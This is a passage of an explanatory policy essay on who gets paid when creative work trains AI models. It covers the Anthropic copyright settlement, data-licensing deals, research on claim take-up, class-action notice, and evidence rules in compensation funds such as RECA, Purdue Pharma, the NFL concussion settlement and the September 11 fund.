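In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) and other writers' organisations called on publishers to give up their claims on books that had long been out of print, whether or not the rights had reverted. An author whose publisher did so would receive the full $3,127 instead of half. That month the Guild also called on publishers to pay authors whose books they had failed to register.

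Publishers have the stronger legal case. A publisher that still holds the rights is the legal owner, and the class definition includes legal owners. The Guild accepts in its guidance that a publisher may have a valid claim if the rights reverted after August 10, 2022, so its request relies on publishers' goodwill. Publishers can also point to the money they spent on advances, editing and printing, often before they knew whether a book would sell. The Association of American Publishers' *AAP Welcomes Court's Final Settlement Approval in Bartz v. Anthropic* describes the settlement as a payment to authors and publishers, and the International Publishers Association's *Judge approves $1.5bn AI copyright settlement* stresses the investment behind the books as well as the talent.

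The argument from investment weakens the longer a book has been off sale. A publisher that stopped selling a novel in 1995 has made no recent investment in it, and the novel's author could often have recovered the rights by writing a letter. Two authors with identical contracts, whose books have been off sale equally long, can thus receive different amounts because only one of them sent that letter. The contract formally excludes the other author from half the payment, but in practice the cause is a procedural burden, much like a claim form the author didn't know about.

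### Who gets paid in licensing deals

No court supervises how the money is divided when an AI developer buys data directly from a company. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, compiled 24 major deals made between 2020 and 2025 from public announcements, company filings and press reports. They concluded that only seven paid the original creators and the other 17 rewarded only intermediaries.

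The paper's table supports a more cautious conclusion. Of its 24 entries, nine are marked as paying creators nothing and seven as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. The other eight pay creators, but one of them is the Anthropic settlement, which isn't a licensing deal. The 24 also include a takeover of a software company and free collections of web data. Among the licensing and data-supply deals with a definite answer, seven paid creators and nine did not. The sample is small and covers only deals that became public, so it can't give a reliable rate for the whole market.

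The table below shows six of the deals. The third column gives the usual legal basis on which such a company can sell the work.

| Seller and buyers | Reported price | Basis for selling | Creators' share, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins to Microsoft | $5,000 per book | Publishing contract | Half |
| Le Monde to OpenAI and Perplexity | Undisclosed | Employment | 25 percent of revenue |
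| Shutterstock to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple | $25–30 million per deal | Contributor licence | Partial, through a royalty fund |
| Reddit to Google | About $60 million a year | Terms of service | None |
| Wiley to Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity | $23 million | Publishing agreements | None |
| News Corp to OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | Mostly employment | None |

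HarperCollins asked authors for permission to license selected nonfiction books for AI training. Those who agreed received $2,500 per book, about $940 more than an author's default share of the Anthropic settlement. Asking was prudent because older contracts don't mention AI training, so an author could dispute whether the publisher had the right to license a book for it.

Le Monde's journalists are the most interesting exception, because the newspaper could have relied on its ownership of their articles. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute the journalists' 25 percent share to union leverage. French law also helped, because it already entitled journalists to part of what online platforms pay newspapers for using their articles. News Corp's journalists do much the same work but had no such share. So the difference in pay came from bargaining power and national law, and had little to do with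 how useful the articles were for training.

Academics are in a weaker position because they often sign over their journal articles without receiving royalties, so they are not even beneficial owners. Wiley also publishes books, whose authors may have royalty clauses that cover licensing income, but the survey's single entry for Wiley doesn't separate books from journals. Some book authors may therefore have received money from a deal that the survey records as paying authors nothing.

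Reddit's users get nothing from the Google deal, but an equal division would have given them little. Reddit reported about 73 million daily users around the time of the deal, so each would get about 82 cents a year from the $60 million annual payment. Not all of those users write posts, and a fairer division would give more to the people who write most. Even so, sending each user a cheque would use up much of the money.

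Shutterstock reduces that cost by paying people who already have accounts with it. Its contributor fund pays each person according to how much of their work is in the datasets Shutterstock licenses, and contributors don't have to file a claim. The sums can still be small. Freepik, another image library, licensed about 200 million pictures for around $6 million, or about 3 cents each. A photographer with 1,000 pictures in that collection would have earned about $30 even if Freepik had passed on all the money.

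### Contributors with no right to license

Some people help build AI systems without owning anything they could license. Data labellers write example answers, sort images and judge which of two responses is better, and developers use the results to train models. A rating or one-word label is too slight for copyright to protect. A detailed answer by a doctor or lawyer may qualify, but the worker's contract normally gives the rights to the company. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers at hourly rates, among the seven deals that paid creators, but these experts have no claim to later income from the models.

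The case for paying labellers more differs from the case for paying writers whose books were pirated. Labellers agreed to the work and were paid a fixed sum with no share of the profits, while the writers gave no permission and were paid nothing. The labellers' best argument is that they had little choice about the terms. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the labelling company Scale AI, but labelling data did not in itself give workers a stake in the company to sell.

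Forum posters have copyright in anything original they write, but it protects only their wording. If someone explains in two sentences how to fix a printer, a model can learn the fix, which nobody owns. Hardly anyone registers a forum post, so a registration requirement like the one that excluded most books from the Anthropic settlement would exclude nearly all posters too. Platforms can argue that users got free use of the service in return for their posts, but many people accepted that exchange before they could have known that their posts would train commercial AI models.

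Singers and actors face a similar limit, because copyright does not protect a style. US law expressly allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sound of an existing one. A singer's record company often owns the recordings as well, so it may be the only party able to license them for training. State laws on the commercial use of a person's identity give performers some protection. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement that used an imitation of her voice. That ruling covers a recognisable imitation used to sell something, and would not clearly help a singer whose recordings were only used to train a model to phrase melodies.

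Patients can contribute valuable data without owning it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a deal in which Tempus, a medical data company, licensed anonymised patient and genetic data for $200 million over three years, and the patients received nothing. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a man did not own the cells his doctors had removed and used to develop a commercial cell line, although he could sue them for failing to disclose their financial interest.

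Copyright is a reasonable test of whose permission a developer needed, so it suits a settlement over piracy, but it is a poor measure of contribution. The Anthropic settlement pays the same amount for a picture book as for a 1,200-page reference work, whether or not either helped to train a model. Labellers whose work did help to train one have no copyright claim.

The alternative is to pay people according to how much their data improved a model, but nobody can yet measure this precisely. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe the calculation as computationally intractable when a model trains on millions of sources. The value of a piece of data also depends on what else the developer has. The ten-thousandth explanation of photosynthesis adds almost nothing, although its writer may have worked as hard as the first writer did. A scheme can use a rough substitute, such as the number of a contributor's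 images in Shutterstock's datasets. Images are easy to count, but this method treats a thousand near-identical photographs of one sunset as a thousand contributions.

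## Who files a claim and who does not

An author who owns the rights to a book on the Works List receives nothing from the Anthropic settlement unless that author or a co-owner files a claim. Economists have studied claiming for decades, mostly in welfare programmes, and they call the share of eligible people who receive a benefit its take-up. They disagree about whether a tiresome application keeps out the people who need the money least or those who need it most.

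### When filing is worth the trouble

A person who weighs the decision coolly files a claim when

p × B > L + F + W

Here p is the chance of approval, B is the payment, L is the cost of learning about the scheme, F is the cost of filling in the form and finding the documents, and W is the cost of waiting for the money. The left side depends on what the person believes. Someone who thinks the payment is tiny, or that the notice is a scam, may not file even when filing would be worthwhile. Someone who never hears of the scheme doesn't make the calculation.

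Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that "ordeals" can be useful. Ordeals are requirements that burden applicants and benefit nobody directly, such as tedious paperwork. Suppose a payment would be worth 100 units of welfare to one applicant and 10 to another. An ordeal that reduces each applicant's welfare by 11 units deters only the one who would gain 10. This can screen out people with less need even if the government cannot observe who is needy, and the money saved can go to the remaining applicants.

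The argument holds only if an ordeal burdens impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for. Nichols and Zeckhauser's example was a rule that Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, would cover certain patients only if they stayed in hospital. Most severely ill patients would want to be there anyway, so the rule is little burden to them. But it was a burden for a little girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, and President Reagan had the rule waived for her.

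Whether a claim form meets this condition depends on who finds forms burdensome. Suppose a settlement pays $100 to anyone who bought a faulty appliance, and waiting for the money is as bad for each claimant as losing $5. The figures in the table are invented.

| Claimant | Chance of approval | Expected payment | Time needed | Cost of an hour | Total cost | Files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner with a receipt | 90% | $90 | 2 hours | $15 | $35 | Yes |
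| Consultant who fills in the form personally | 90% | $90 | 2 hours | $150 | $305 | No |
| Cleaner who reads little English and has lost the receipt | 50% | $50 | 8 hours | $15 | $125 | No |
| Consultant who gives the form to an assistant | 90% | $90 | 30 minutes | $30 | $20 | Yes |

If a cleaner and a consultant each fill in the claim form themselves with the receipt at hand, the cleaner files and the consultant doesn't bother, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would hope. If the cleaner has to find a translator and a bank statement while the consultant has someone else do the paperwork, the money goes to the consultant. In an online appendix, Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model can produce this reversal when applying takes mental effort instead of time, because that effort may be hardest for the neediest people.

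### Closed disability offices

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested the theory on American disability benefits. The Social Security Administration had closed 118 local offices since 2000. Staff at these offices help people apply, but state agencies make the medical decisions, so a closing made applying harder without changing who qualified. The agency tended to close offices in areas that had fewer people and had other offices nearby, but the timing of each closing looked random. Deshpande and Li therefore compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later.

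Applications fell by 10 percent after a closing and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent, and both effects lasted for at least two years. An average postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards per quarter. This implies that roughly four in five of the people deterred from applying would have received benefits, compared with about 55 percent of applicants in the comparison areas. The extra difficulty therefore mostly deterred people the programme would have found eligible.

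The closings also affected some groups more than others. Applications fell by 14 percent among people who had not finished high school and by 5 percent among college graduates. They barely changed among the most severely disabled applicants or among those who would never have qualified. The largest fall, 34 percent, was among people with valid claims that examiners tend to reject at first and accept only on appeal.

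Deshpande and Li attributed 54 percent of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices and 4 percent to longer drives, although the average wait at those offices rose by less than five minutes. If people had simply been trading time against money, their behaviour would imply that they valued an hour at about $100, yet the average applicant in the comparison areas had earned about $15,000 a year. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a careful calculation, so small obstacles probably put people off more than the lost time alone would.

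Deshpande and Li estimated that the social costs of the closings were 5.4 times the benefits, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only the most severely disabled people deserve disability payments, however, the benefits of the closings exceed their costs. Whether the closings were worthwhile therefore depends on whom the programme is meant to pay as well as on who gives up.

### Letters about food aid

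In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied the opposite change, making an application easier. They randomly divided about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania into three equal groups. All of them were aged 60 or over, had Medicaid and were probably eligible for SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, but had not enrolled. One group received a letter and a reminder postcard saying that they probably qualified and giving a number to call. Another received nearly the same letter, but the number connected them to a nonprofit whose staff filled in the application with them and helped them collect documents. The third group received nothing.

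| Group | Enrolled within nine months | Cost per additional enrollee |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 6% | |
| Information | 11% | About $20 |
| Information and help with applying | 18% | About $60 |

A letter nearly doubled SNAP enrolment, and adding help with the form tripled it. Without the reminder postcard, the effect of the information fell by about a fifth, so some people had probably just forgotten to apply. The average benefit for an elderly household was about $1,500 a year, so even $60 is a low cost for finding an eligible person.

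But the additional enrollees were less needy than the people who enrolled without any contact. They qualified for smaller benefits, had been ill less often and were more likely to speak English as their main language. This fits Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory, since the obstacles had evidently been keeping out people with less to gain. However, about 70 percent of the people who received letters never called, and they appeared needier than those who did. They may need a different kind of approach.

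These results may not hold for every scheme. In an Indonesian experiment that Deshpande and Li discuss, making households apply in person for a welfare programme screened out those with higher incomes. But the American studies show that nobody can assume a form will screen out the people who need help least.

A settlement also has a different purpose from a welfare programme. Every listed book earns the same payment whether its author is rich or poor, so deterring a wealthy author saves no public money and only moves that author's payment to other claimants. The only people to screen out are those claiming books they don't own. A long form is no harder for them to fill in than for the real owners, but a publishing contract is harder for them to produce.

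### The count in the Anthropic settlement

Claims for the Anthropic settlement opened in October 2025 and closed on March 30, 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits, reported the earliest claim count that October. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Tracker* reported a count from January, and Writer Beware reported the March count. Jane Friedman's *High claim rate in Anthropic lawsuit*, on a publishing-industry news site, reported the count after the deadline.

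| Date | Claims | Works claimed | Share of the 482,460 listed works |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Not reported | 58,788 | 12.2% |
| January 14, 2026 | 56,798 | 161,691 | 33.5% |
| March 19, 2026 | 99,450 | 264,809 | 54.9% |
| April 16, 2026 | 119,876 | 440,490 | 91.3% |

Class counsel rounded the March figure down to 54 percent. Writer Beware reported that the share had risen to 92.77 percent by the approval hearing on May 14, but Judge Martínez-Olguín used the April figure in her final order.

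The early numbers understated the final result. In December 2025, one class member objected that the claims rate did "not bode well for full participation", which was a fair reading at the time. But about 40 percent of the claimed works came in after March 19, along with only 17 percent of the claims. Claims in those last weeks added an average of 8.6 works each to the total, compared with 2.7 before then. The obvious explanation is that publishers filed for long lists of books shortly before the deadline, but the court filings don't break the claims down by type of claimant.

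The surge in claims reduced payments to those who had already filed. Based on the legal fees that counsel were then requesting, the Authors Guild calculated that each work would have earned about $4,876 if claims had stopped at the March level, compared with $2,931 at the April level. The Guild had urged authors to file before the deadline, and the claims this brought in reduced payments to members who had filed early.

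### Other class actions

The Law Reporters' *Thousands of Authors Seek Share of Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) compares the 91 percent with the 9 percent median in the FTC's study of consumer class actions. That study covered 149 settlements from seven large administrators, mostly from 2013 to 2015. FTC staff calculated the claims rate by dividing the number of claims by the number of people who received a direct notice. The rate for all notices combined was lower, at 4 percent, because the settlements with the most recipients tended to have the lowest rates.

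Claims rates averaged about 10 percent in settlements that mailed a packet, usually with a claim form inside, about 6 percent in those that used postcards, and about 3 percent in those that used email. Postcards with a tear-off claim form did about as well as packets. The FTC's staff warned that the type of notice may not have caused these differences, since a company that can mail a packet to every customer probably has better records and a closer relationship with its customers. Claims rates were also higher when the notice said prominently and in plain English that money was available.

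Two findings are surprising given the economists' condition. FTC staff found no significant relationship between the claims rate and the size of the payment or the length of the form. But half of the settlements had a median payment of $69 or less, and nine in ten paid $500 or less. When payments are this small, people may throw the notice away without reading far enough to learn the amount. The sample can't show how a $3,000 payment would affect the claims rate.

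In a separate experiment, FTC staff showed class-action emails to members of an internet panel. Only 38 percent could tell from the inbox that the message was about a settlement or refund, and 41 percent understood what they had to do to get the money. More people said they would open the email if its subject line did not mention a class action. Many were understandably suspicious of the messages.

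### Why owners claimed so many books

The payment in the Anthropic settlement was about 45 times the FTC's median payment. An author who expected half of $3,127 and valued an hour at $100 would come out ahead after a full day of paperwork. Few needed that long, because the default split meant most didn't have to produce a contract. For a payment of this size, the time it takes to file hardly matters, and the remaining obstacle is not knowing about the payment.

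According to the final order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the administrator gathered names and addresses from the Authors Guild, the Science Fiction Writers of America, the Authors' Registry and more than 170 publishers to notify potential claimants. It added details from the Copyright Office, Amazon, the agency that issues American ISBNs and web searches. Notices not returned as undeliverable went to people associated with 99.5 percent of the listed works. The administrator also sent reminders by post and email and bought advertising that appeared 100 million times on social media and in search results.

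Writers' organisations also told their members about the settlement, and newsletters for writers and publishers carried the news. This probably made the settlement more credible as well as better known, since an author who would delete an unexpected email about a $3,000 payment may believe the same message from the Authors Guild. Buyers of a faulty product usually have no such organisation.

Publishers could file for all their books at once. A publisher with 1,000 listed books and a half share of each stood to collect about $1.56 million, so it had a strong reason to file. Lieff Cabraser reported that a high claims rate was a stated aim of class counsel's distribution plan, and letting publishers file in bulk was an efficient way to get one.

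The way claims are counted also raised the claims rate, since a work counts as claimed if any one of its owners files. Suppose authors file for half of their books and publishers for 80 percent, independently of each other. Only 10 percent of the books would then go unclaimed, so the claims rate for works would be 90 percent, higher than the rate for either group.

The registration rule also raised the claims rate. Because the class covered only books registered in time, it included many established publishers and the authors who work with them. It excluded owners of self-published and foreign books without an American registration, who would often have been harder to find and less likely to hear from a trade body. With a broader class, the claims rate would very likely have been lower and more people would have been paid.

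### Works and people

The 91.3 percent claims rate counts works, and the share of people who filed could be almost any size. If one novelist files for 91 listed books and nine authors with one book each never hear about the settlement, 91 percent of the works are claimed, but only one author in ten has filed or will be paid.

The share of owners who file can also be lower than the share of authors in line for payment. A publisher might have 1,000 authors with one listed book each. If it files for 900 of the books and names their authors, and 100 of those authors also file for themselves, only about 10 percent of the owners have filed. But 90 percent of the authors are in line for payment, because the settlement pays a non-filing author whose publisher has filed.

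Dividing claims by notices gives the only rough filing rate for people, about 20 percent, or 24 percent using only the 506,194 notices that did not come back. The true share of owners who filed could be higher or lower, because these rates are based on counts of claims and notices, not owners.

One author objected to having several claim numbers, and the administrator confirmed receiving two claims from that author. The mailing list could include writers who had sold their rights outright, or both the old and new publishers of the same book. Some owners may also have filed without receiving a notice.

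This rough figure can be compared with those for other class actions because it is calculated the way the FTC calculated its own. The Anthropic settlement's rate was about twice the FTC's median of 9 percent. About a quarter of the settlements in the FTC's data had rates of 19 percent or more, and a tenth had rates of 34 percent or more. The Anthropic rate was good but not extraordinary, and most of the gap between 9 and 91 percent comes from counting books instead of people.

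### Notice and deadlines

Undeliverable notices explain only a small share of the unclaimed works. Of the 41,970 works that went unclaimed, at least 94 percent had a notice that the administrator could treat as delivered, since only 2,346 listed works lacked one. Perhaps the notice went to an old address, the reader took it for a scam, or the book's author had died and an heir didn't recognise the title.

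Delivering the notice is nearly enough to satisfy the law. A court must order the best practicable notice, and a guide for federal judges treats reaching 70 to 95 percent of a class as reasonable, without measuring how many recipients understood the letter. Martínez-Olguín rejected every objection to the notice, including complaints that the notice period was too short. Class counsel's *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) put that period at 56 days, while the district's guidance requires 35. The court had moved the opt-out deadline several times, from January 7 to February 9, and the claims deadline by a week.

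Class members who wanted to keep their right to sue over the downloads had to send an opt-out letter. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the letter had to list the title, author, registration number and ISBN or ASIN of every book, describe the class member's interest in each, give contact details for any other owners and include a statement under penalty of perjury. Class members who did nothing lost the right to sue.

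The hardest case was that of Esquivel, an author who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish. She heard about the settlement from a friend on February 10, 2026, one day after the opt-out deadline. She told the court that she could not understand the notice and that nobody had provided a Spanish translation. She and her nephew and co-author, Castells, spoke to a lawyer on February 12, and Castells sent his opt-out request four days later. Esquivel had a stroke and did not send hers until March 30.

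A court can accept a late request if the person shows "excusable neglect". In March, before Esquivel had filed, class counsel wrote in a proposed order that no late request had met this test. In July, Martínez-Olguín accepted the late requests from both Castells and Esquivel. Castells had never received the notice and was only a week late. For Esquivel, the judge relied on the stroke, the language and when Esquivel first learned of the case.

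On the same day, the judge denied a June 30 request to opt out from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills. The administrator had mailed him a notice in December, a reminder in March and another notice in April, and none of the mail was returned. Passman had also asked his publisher about the settlement in April. The judge wrote that accepting a request so many months late would undermine the finality of the settlement. She refused seven other late requests because none gave an adequate excuse.

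Each of these decisions is easy to defend on its own. But the court could help Esquivel only because a friend happened to tell her and she then found a lawyer within two days. An author with the same language problem and no such friend is bound by the settlement, and is paid only if a co-owner filed. Martínez-Olguín didn't hold that the notice should have been in Spanish, so her ruling doesn't help that author. Research on benefits suggests the group may not be tiny. In Pennsylvania, people who responded to letters were more likely to speak English than those who enrolled unprompted. Deshpande and Li's estimates for applicants who don't speak English were too imprecise to show whether the closings affected them more.

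Translating the notice would have been cheap next to the $15 million the administrator expected to spend. Choosing the languages would have been harder. The administrator could have based the choice on the countries in its address list, or put a line in a dozen languages at the top of each notice with a link to translations.

### The case for requiring claims

Critics of claim forms want administrators to post cheques instead. Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, argued in *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* (2019) that low claims rates and high cheque-cashing rates show that people want the money and the paperwork stops them. Results from the FTC's refund programmes support this argument. About 67 percent of people cash a refund cheque sent to them without a claim. When the agency has to ask for claims, 5 to 20 percent of potential claimants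 file, and about 95 percent of those cash the cheque.

Suppose a company owes refunds to 1,000 customers, and 5 percent of the names on its list are wrong. If the FTC's rates apply, posting cheques to the whole list would pay about 637 of the right people and 34 of the wrong ones. A claims process would pay between 48 and 190 people. Reaching several hundred more customers is worth losing 34 cheques. The real difference is probably smaller, because the FTC uses claims mostly when its customer records are poor.

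The calculation changes when the payer doesn't know whom it owes. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement had an address for nearly every book, but those addresses didn't prove ownership. A registration certificate names the owner at the time of registration. Since then the author may have died, the rights may have reverted, or another company may have bought the publisher. The contract that would settle the question is private. Sending $3,127 to the wrong party is also a far more expensive mistake than misdirecting a $60 refund, and the money might be hard to recover.

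Claims also help control fraud. The Works List is public, so anyone can look up a book and pretend to own it. Administrators in the FTC's sample denied 15 percent of claims. That is an upper limit on the fraud they caught, because many of those claims were incomplete or came from people outside the class. The most useful checks are harder for an impostor to pass than for an owner. For example, a form can require claimants to name their co-owners. A real author can do this from memory, and the publisher can contradict a false answer.

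A deadline for claims is harder to remove. The administrator can't work out the payment per book until it knows how many books have valid claims. If owners of another 40,000 works could come forward after the cheques had gone out, the administrator would have to hold back more than $100 million for them. Defendants also need to know how many people can still sue them, and few would pay $1.5 billion without knowing that.

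These reasons support asking owners for information that only they have, and setting a deadline, but they don't require that an owner who fails to respond get nothing. An administrator could write to the author and publisher named on a book's registration, tell them that each will receive half by a certain date unless somebody objects, and ask for a claim only when the records conflict. Some money would reach the wrong people, such as publishers whose rights had reverted. But the settlement already accepts some errors of this kind, since it pays the default split without anyone checking a contract.

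## Proof of harm and proof of use

A person who files a claim on time can still lose it for lack of evidence. Most Anthropic claimants didn't have this problem, because the Works List already established that the company had downloaded their books. Claimants to American funds for injured people have had it for decades. In three of the four funds below, evidence rules excluded people with real injuries. In the fourth, the administrator did a great deal to help claimants find the evidence they needed.

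### Uranium miners and missing papers

From the 1940s, Navajo miners dug uranium for the US nuclear weapons programme, and many later developed lung disease. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) of 1990 offers them a fixed payment. Under federal regulations (eCFR, *Eligibility Criteria for Claims by Uranium Miners*), a miner receives $100,000 if they developed lung cancer or one of a few other respiratory diseases after a minimum level of radiation exposure.

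Congress spared miners from having to prove that radiation caused their disease, which is the hardest thing to prove. They qualify if they have a listed disease and can document enough exposure, which officials can calculate from the time a person spent in each mine and the radiation levels there. This rule directs the money to people who faced a substantial risk, but it also means that whether a family receives $100,000 can depend on a pay record from the 1950s.

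Many Navajo families had no such record. Leroy Esplain, director of the tribe's Office of Navajo Uranium Workers, called check stubs and similar papers "very difficult and sometimes impossible to obtain" in the Los Angeles Times' 1997 article *Indian Miners Struggle for Compensation*. Of 242 miners who had applied through his office since 1995, 96 (40 percent) had won approval. Nationally, the Justice Department had approved half of the miners' claims it had decided. Some of the 242 may still have been waiting for a decision, so the real gap in approval rates may have been smaller.

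Jerry Fischer, who ran the programme at the Justice Department, said instead that most of the denials were because the miners had not worked underground or had not been exposed to enough radiation. His explanation and Esplain's overlap, because a miner who spent five years underground but can document only two of them will have far less exposure on record than he actually had.

The original Act also required smokers to prove more exposure than non-smokers, since smoking causes lung cancer too. Truthout reported that this rule applied to Navajo miners who smoked pipes in ceremonies, even though a lifetime of ceremonial smoking amounted to less than a pack a day for one year. A miner's widow also had to prove her marriage, but many Navajo couples had married in traditional ceremonies without a government certificate.

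Congress changed several of these rules in 2000. It dropped the distinction between smokers and non-smokers, cut the minimum exposure sharply and made above-ground miners eligible. It also let miners support their work history with a sworn written statement from someone else, such as a former workmate. And it told the Justice Department to make allowances for tribal law and custom, which helped widows of traditional marriages. Even so, according to Truthout, many Navajo families still lack the birth, medical and marriage records that a claim requires.

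RECA expired in 2024, and Congress renewed it in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the renewal moved the cut-off for uranium work from 1971 to the end of 1990 and keeps the programme open until December 31, 2027. It also widened the rules for "downwinders", people who lived near the nuclear tests. Under U.S. Congress' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025), some of them can qualify if they spent at least a year in an affected area between September 1944 and November 1962. A claimant may therefore have to prove in 2027 where they lived as a child in 1950.

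KUER's *Uranium miners and downwinders face a predatory rush to cash in* (2025) reports that Tim Maxwell spent a decade in the vital statistics office of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints helping claimants find residency records and other papers. The church has one of the world's largest genealogical archives, but Maxwell often found nothing for people from tribal communities. The Department of Justice still requires certified or original documents with each claim form. The Navajo Nation (2025) helps its members file for free and has warned them about lawyers who charge for the same service.

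### Opioid prescriptions that nobody kept

Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and invited people harmed by its opioids to submit claims. In an April 2026 report for Reuters, Knauth describes a seven-page form that did not ask for detailed records. Almost 140,000 people had filed one by September 2021. An early version of the bankruptcy plan offered $3,500 to people who had no prescription records but signed an affidavit that they had used the drug. People with records and more serious injuries could have received up to $48,000.

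The US Supreme Court rejected that plan in 2024 because it shielded Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits. Lawyers for the various sides then privately negotiated a new plan that left out the affidavit. ProPublica, working with *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, read nearly 1,000 pages of hearing transcripts and found no in-depth discussion of the change. In May 2025 the trustee who runs the victims' fund asked claimants to prove, within 60 days, that Purdue had made the drug that harmed them. About 63,000 people, or 45 percent, sent evidence. Purdue asked the bankruptcy judge, Sean Lane, to dismiss 57,000 claims because the claimants had not responded, and he has since dismissed nearly all of them.

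The new rule reflects Purdue's position that it should pay only for harm its own products can be shown to have caused. Ed Neiger, a lawyer who helped represent about 30,000 victims, told Knauth that other lawyers in the negotiations had insisted on the kind of proof a lawsuit requires, and that the alternative was to "blow up the settlement". Funds also have good reason to worry about false claims. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt after a data breach, its estate flagged about 157,000 claims as potentially fraudulent, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Approved to Expunge 157,000 Suspicious Bankruptcy Claims* (2025). But 23andMe could check claims against its customer list, and Purdue had no list of the patients who took its pills.

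Most patients could not prove which company made their drugs. A doctor's notes usually name the drug but not its manufacturer, pharmacies switch between suppliers, and many states require pharmacies to keep records for only a few years. Knauth spoke to Mary Anne Blanton, whose mother died at 58 after decades of heavy opioid prescriptions. The hospital records Blanton obtained often did not name the maker. Terry Hughes, a prisoner in West Virginia, wrote to the court that his pharmacy had closed years earlier. Jill Cichowicz expects a payment for her twin brother's death because he kept meticulous notes and the family saved his pill bottles and hired an investigator.

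The trustee asked for records nearly four years after the claims deadline, and pharmacies could lawfully have destroyed many of them by then. If the 2020 form had told claimants what they would need, some could have requested copies in time. Cynthia Munger, who sat on a committee that sought to hold Purdue accountable, told Bloomberg Law in 2023 that the risk of rejection for lack of a prescription was "not properly articulated up front".

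When Lane approved the plan in November 2025, he called the evidence requirement "an exceedingly low bar". It is easier to meet than the standard in a lawsuit, which no individual has ever won against Purdue or the Sacklers over a personal addiction, but harder than the affidavit, which bankruptcy courts have accepted from victims of sexual abuse in the Boy Scouts and the Catholic Church. Paying $3,500 to everyone in the group of 57,000 would have cost about $200 million, a little under a quarter of the $865 million fund. Some of them were probably impostors, but nobody knows how many.

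Another option was to accept proof of the drug without proof of the maker. The California Supreme Court did this in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about a pregnancy drug that many companies had sold. The plaintiff could not show which company's pills her mother had taken, so the court allowed her to recover from the main manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. On that principle, if Purdue had made a fifth of the oxycodone sold in a state, its fund could have paid a fifth of the normal award, or $1,600 instead of $8,000, to anyone with an oxycodone prescription there. This would have helped families like the Blantons, but not people with no medical records.

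Missed deadlines were easier to overcome. The bankruptcy court's *Memorandum Decision and Order on the Late Claim Motions* covers 17 people who asked to file late. The trust handling the matter did not oppose 13 of them, including prisoners without internet access and people affected by illness or a tornado. Lane refused the other four. The 13 still need a record showing that Purdue made their pills.

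### Race-adjusted scores in the NFL settlement

The National Football League (NFL) agreed in a class-action settlement to pay retired players with brain diseases linked to concussions. Players with dementia had to take cognitive tests. Almost none had taken the same tests before playing professionally, so a doctor had to estimate each man's healthy score and measure the decline from there. The estimates could take race into account, a practice known as race-norming, which assumed that Black men started from a lower level.

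In a hypothetical example, a healthy white retiree is expected to score 50 on a test, and a healthy Black retiree of the same age and education is expected to score 44. A claimant must score at least 15 points below the expected score to qualify for an award. If both men now score 32, the white retiree is 18 points below his expected score and receives an award, while the Black retiree is 12 points below his and receives nothing.

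Doctors had a medical reason for adjusting scores by race. Black Americans had on average attended worse schools, and without an adjustment a doctor might diagnose dementia in a healthy patient who had simply had a poor education, leading to needless treatment and distress. But when a compensation fund uses the same adjustment, it also makes it harder for sick people to get paid. Race is also a crude substitute for schooling, and most NFL players had attended college.

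The players could not easily have discovered the problem from a denial. WHYY's *NFL agrees to end race-based brain testing in $1B settlement* reports that the practice became public only after two Black former players, Najeh Davenport and Kevin Henry, sued. Judge Anita Brody dismissed their 2020 lawsuit but ordered the parties to address the issue, according to PBS. By then, more than 2,000 men had sought dementia awards, which averaged about $600,000. Only three in ten were paid, according to Associated Press figures carried by KGUN 9. That figure covers players of all races, so it doesn't show how many claims failed because of the adjustment.

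In March 2022, Brody approved new rules that allowed Black retirees whose dementia claims had failed to have their old tests rescored or seek new ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New rules approved to end race-norming in NFL concussion testing and payouts* (2022). Later that year, *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022), an article on the league's website, reported that hundreds of men newly qualified for awards.

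This repair was easier than the others because the testers had kept the scores, so the administrator could apply a new formula to them without asking the players for anything. The NFL's fund also had no cap, so the league paid for the correction, which lawyers expected to cost $100 million or more. In the Purdue fund, by contrast, each additional successful claim leaves less for the other claimants.

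The September 11 Victim Compensation Fund also had to choose a baseline, and it chose one that favoured claimants. It used men's figures for all victims when estimating how many more years each would have worked. American men on average work longer than women, so separate tables would have lowered the awards for women's families.

### Personal help at the September 11 fund

Congress created the September 11 fund 11 days after the attacks in 2001, partly to protect airlines from lawsuits. Families who accepted its money gave up the right to sue. *Final Report of the Special Master* (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, 2004) describes how the fund worked. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran it, distributed just over $7 billion, and the average award for a death exceeded $2 million.

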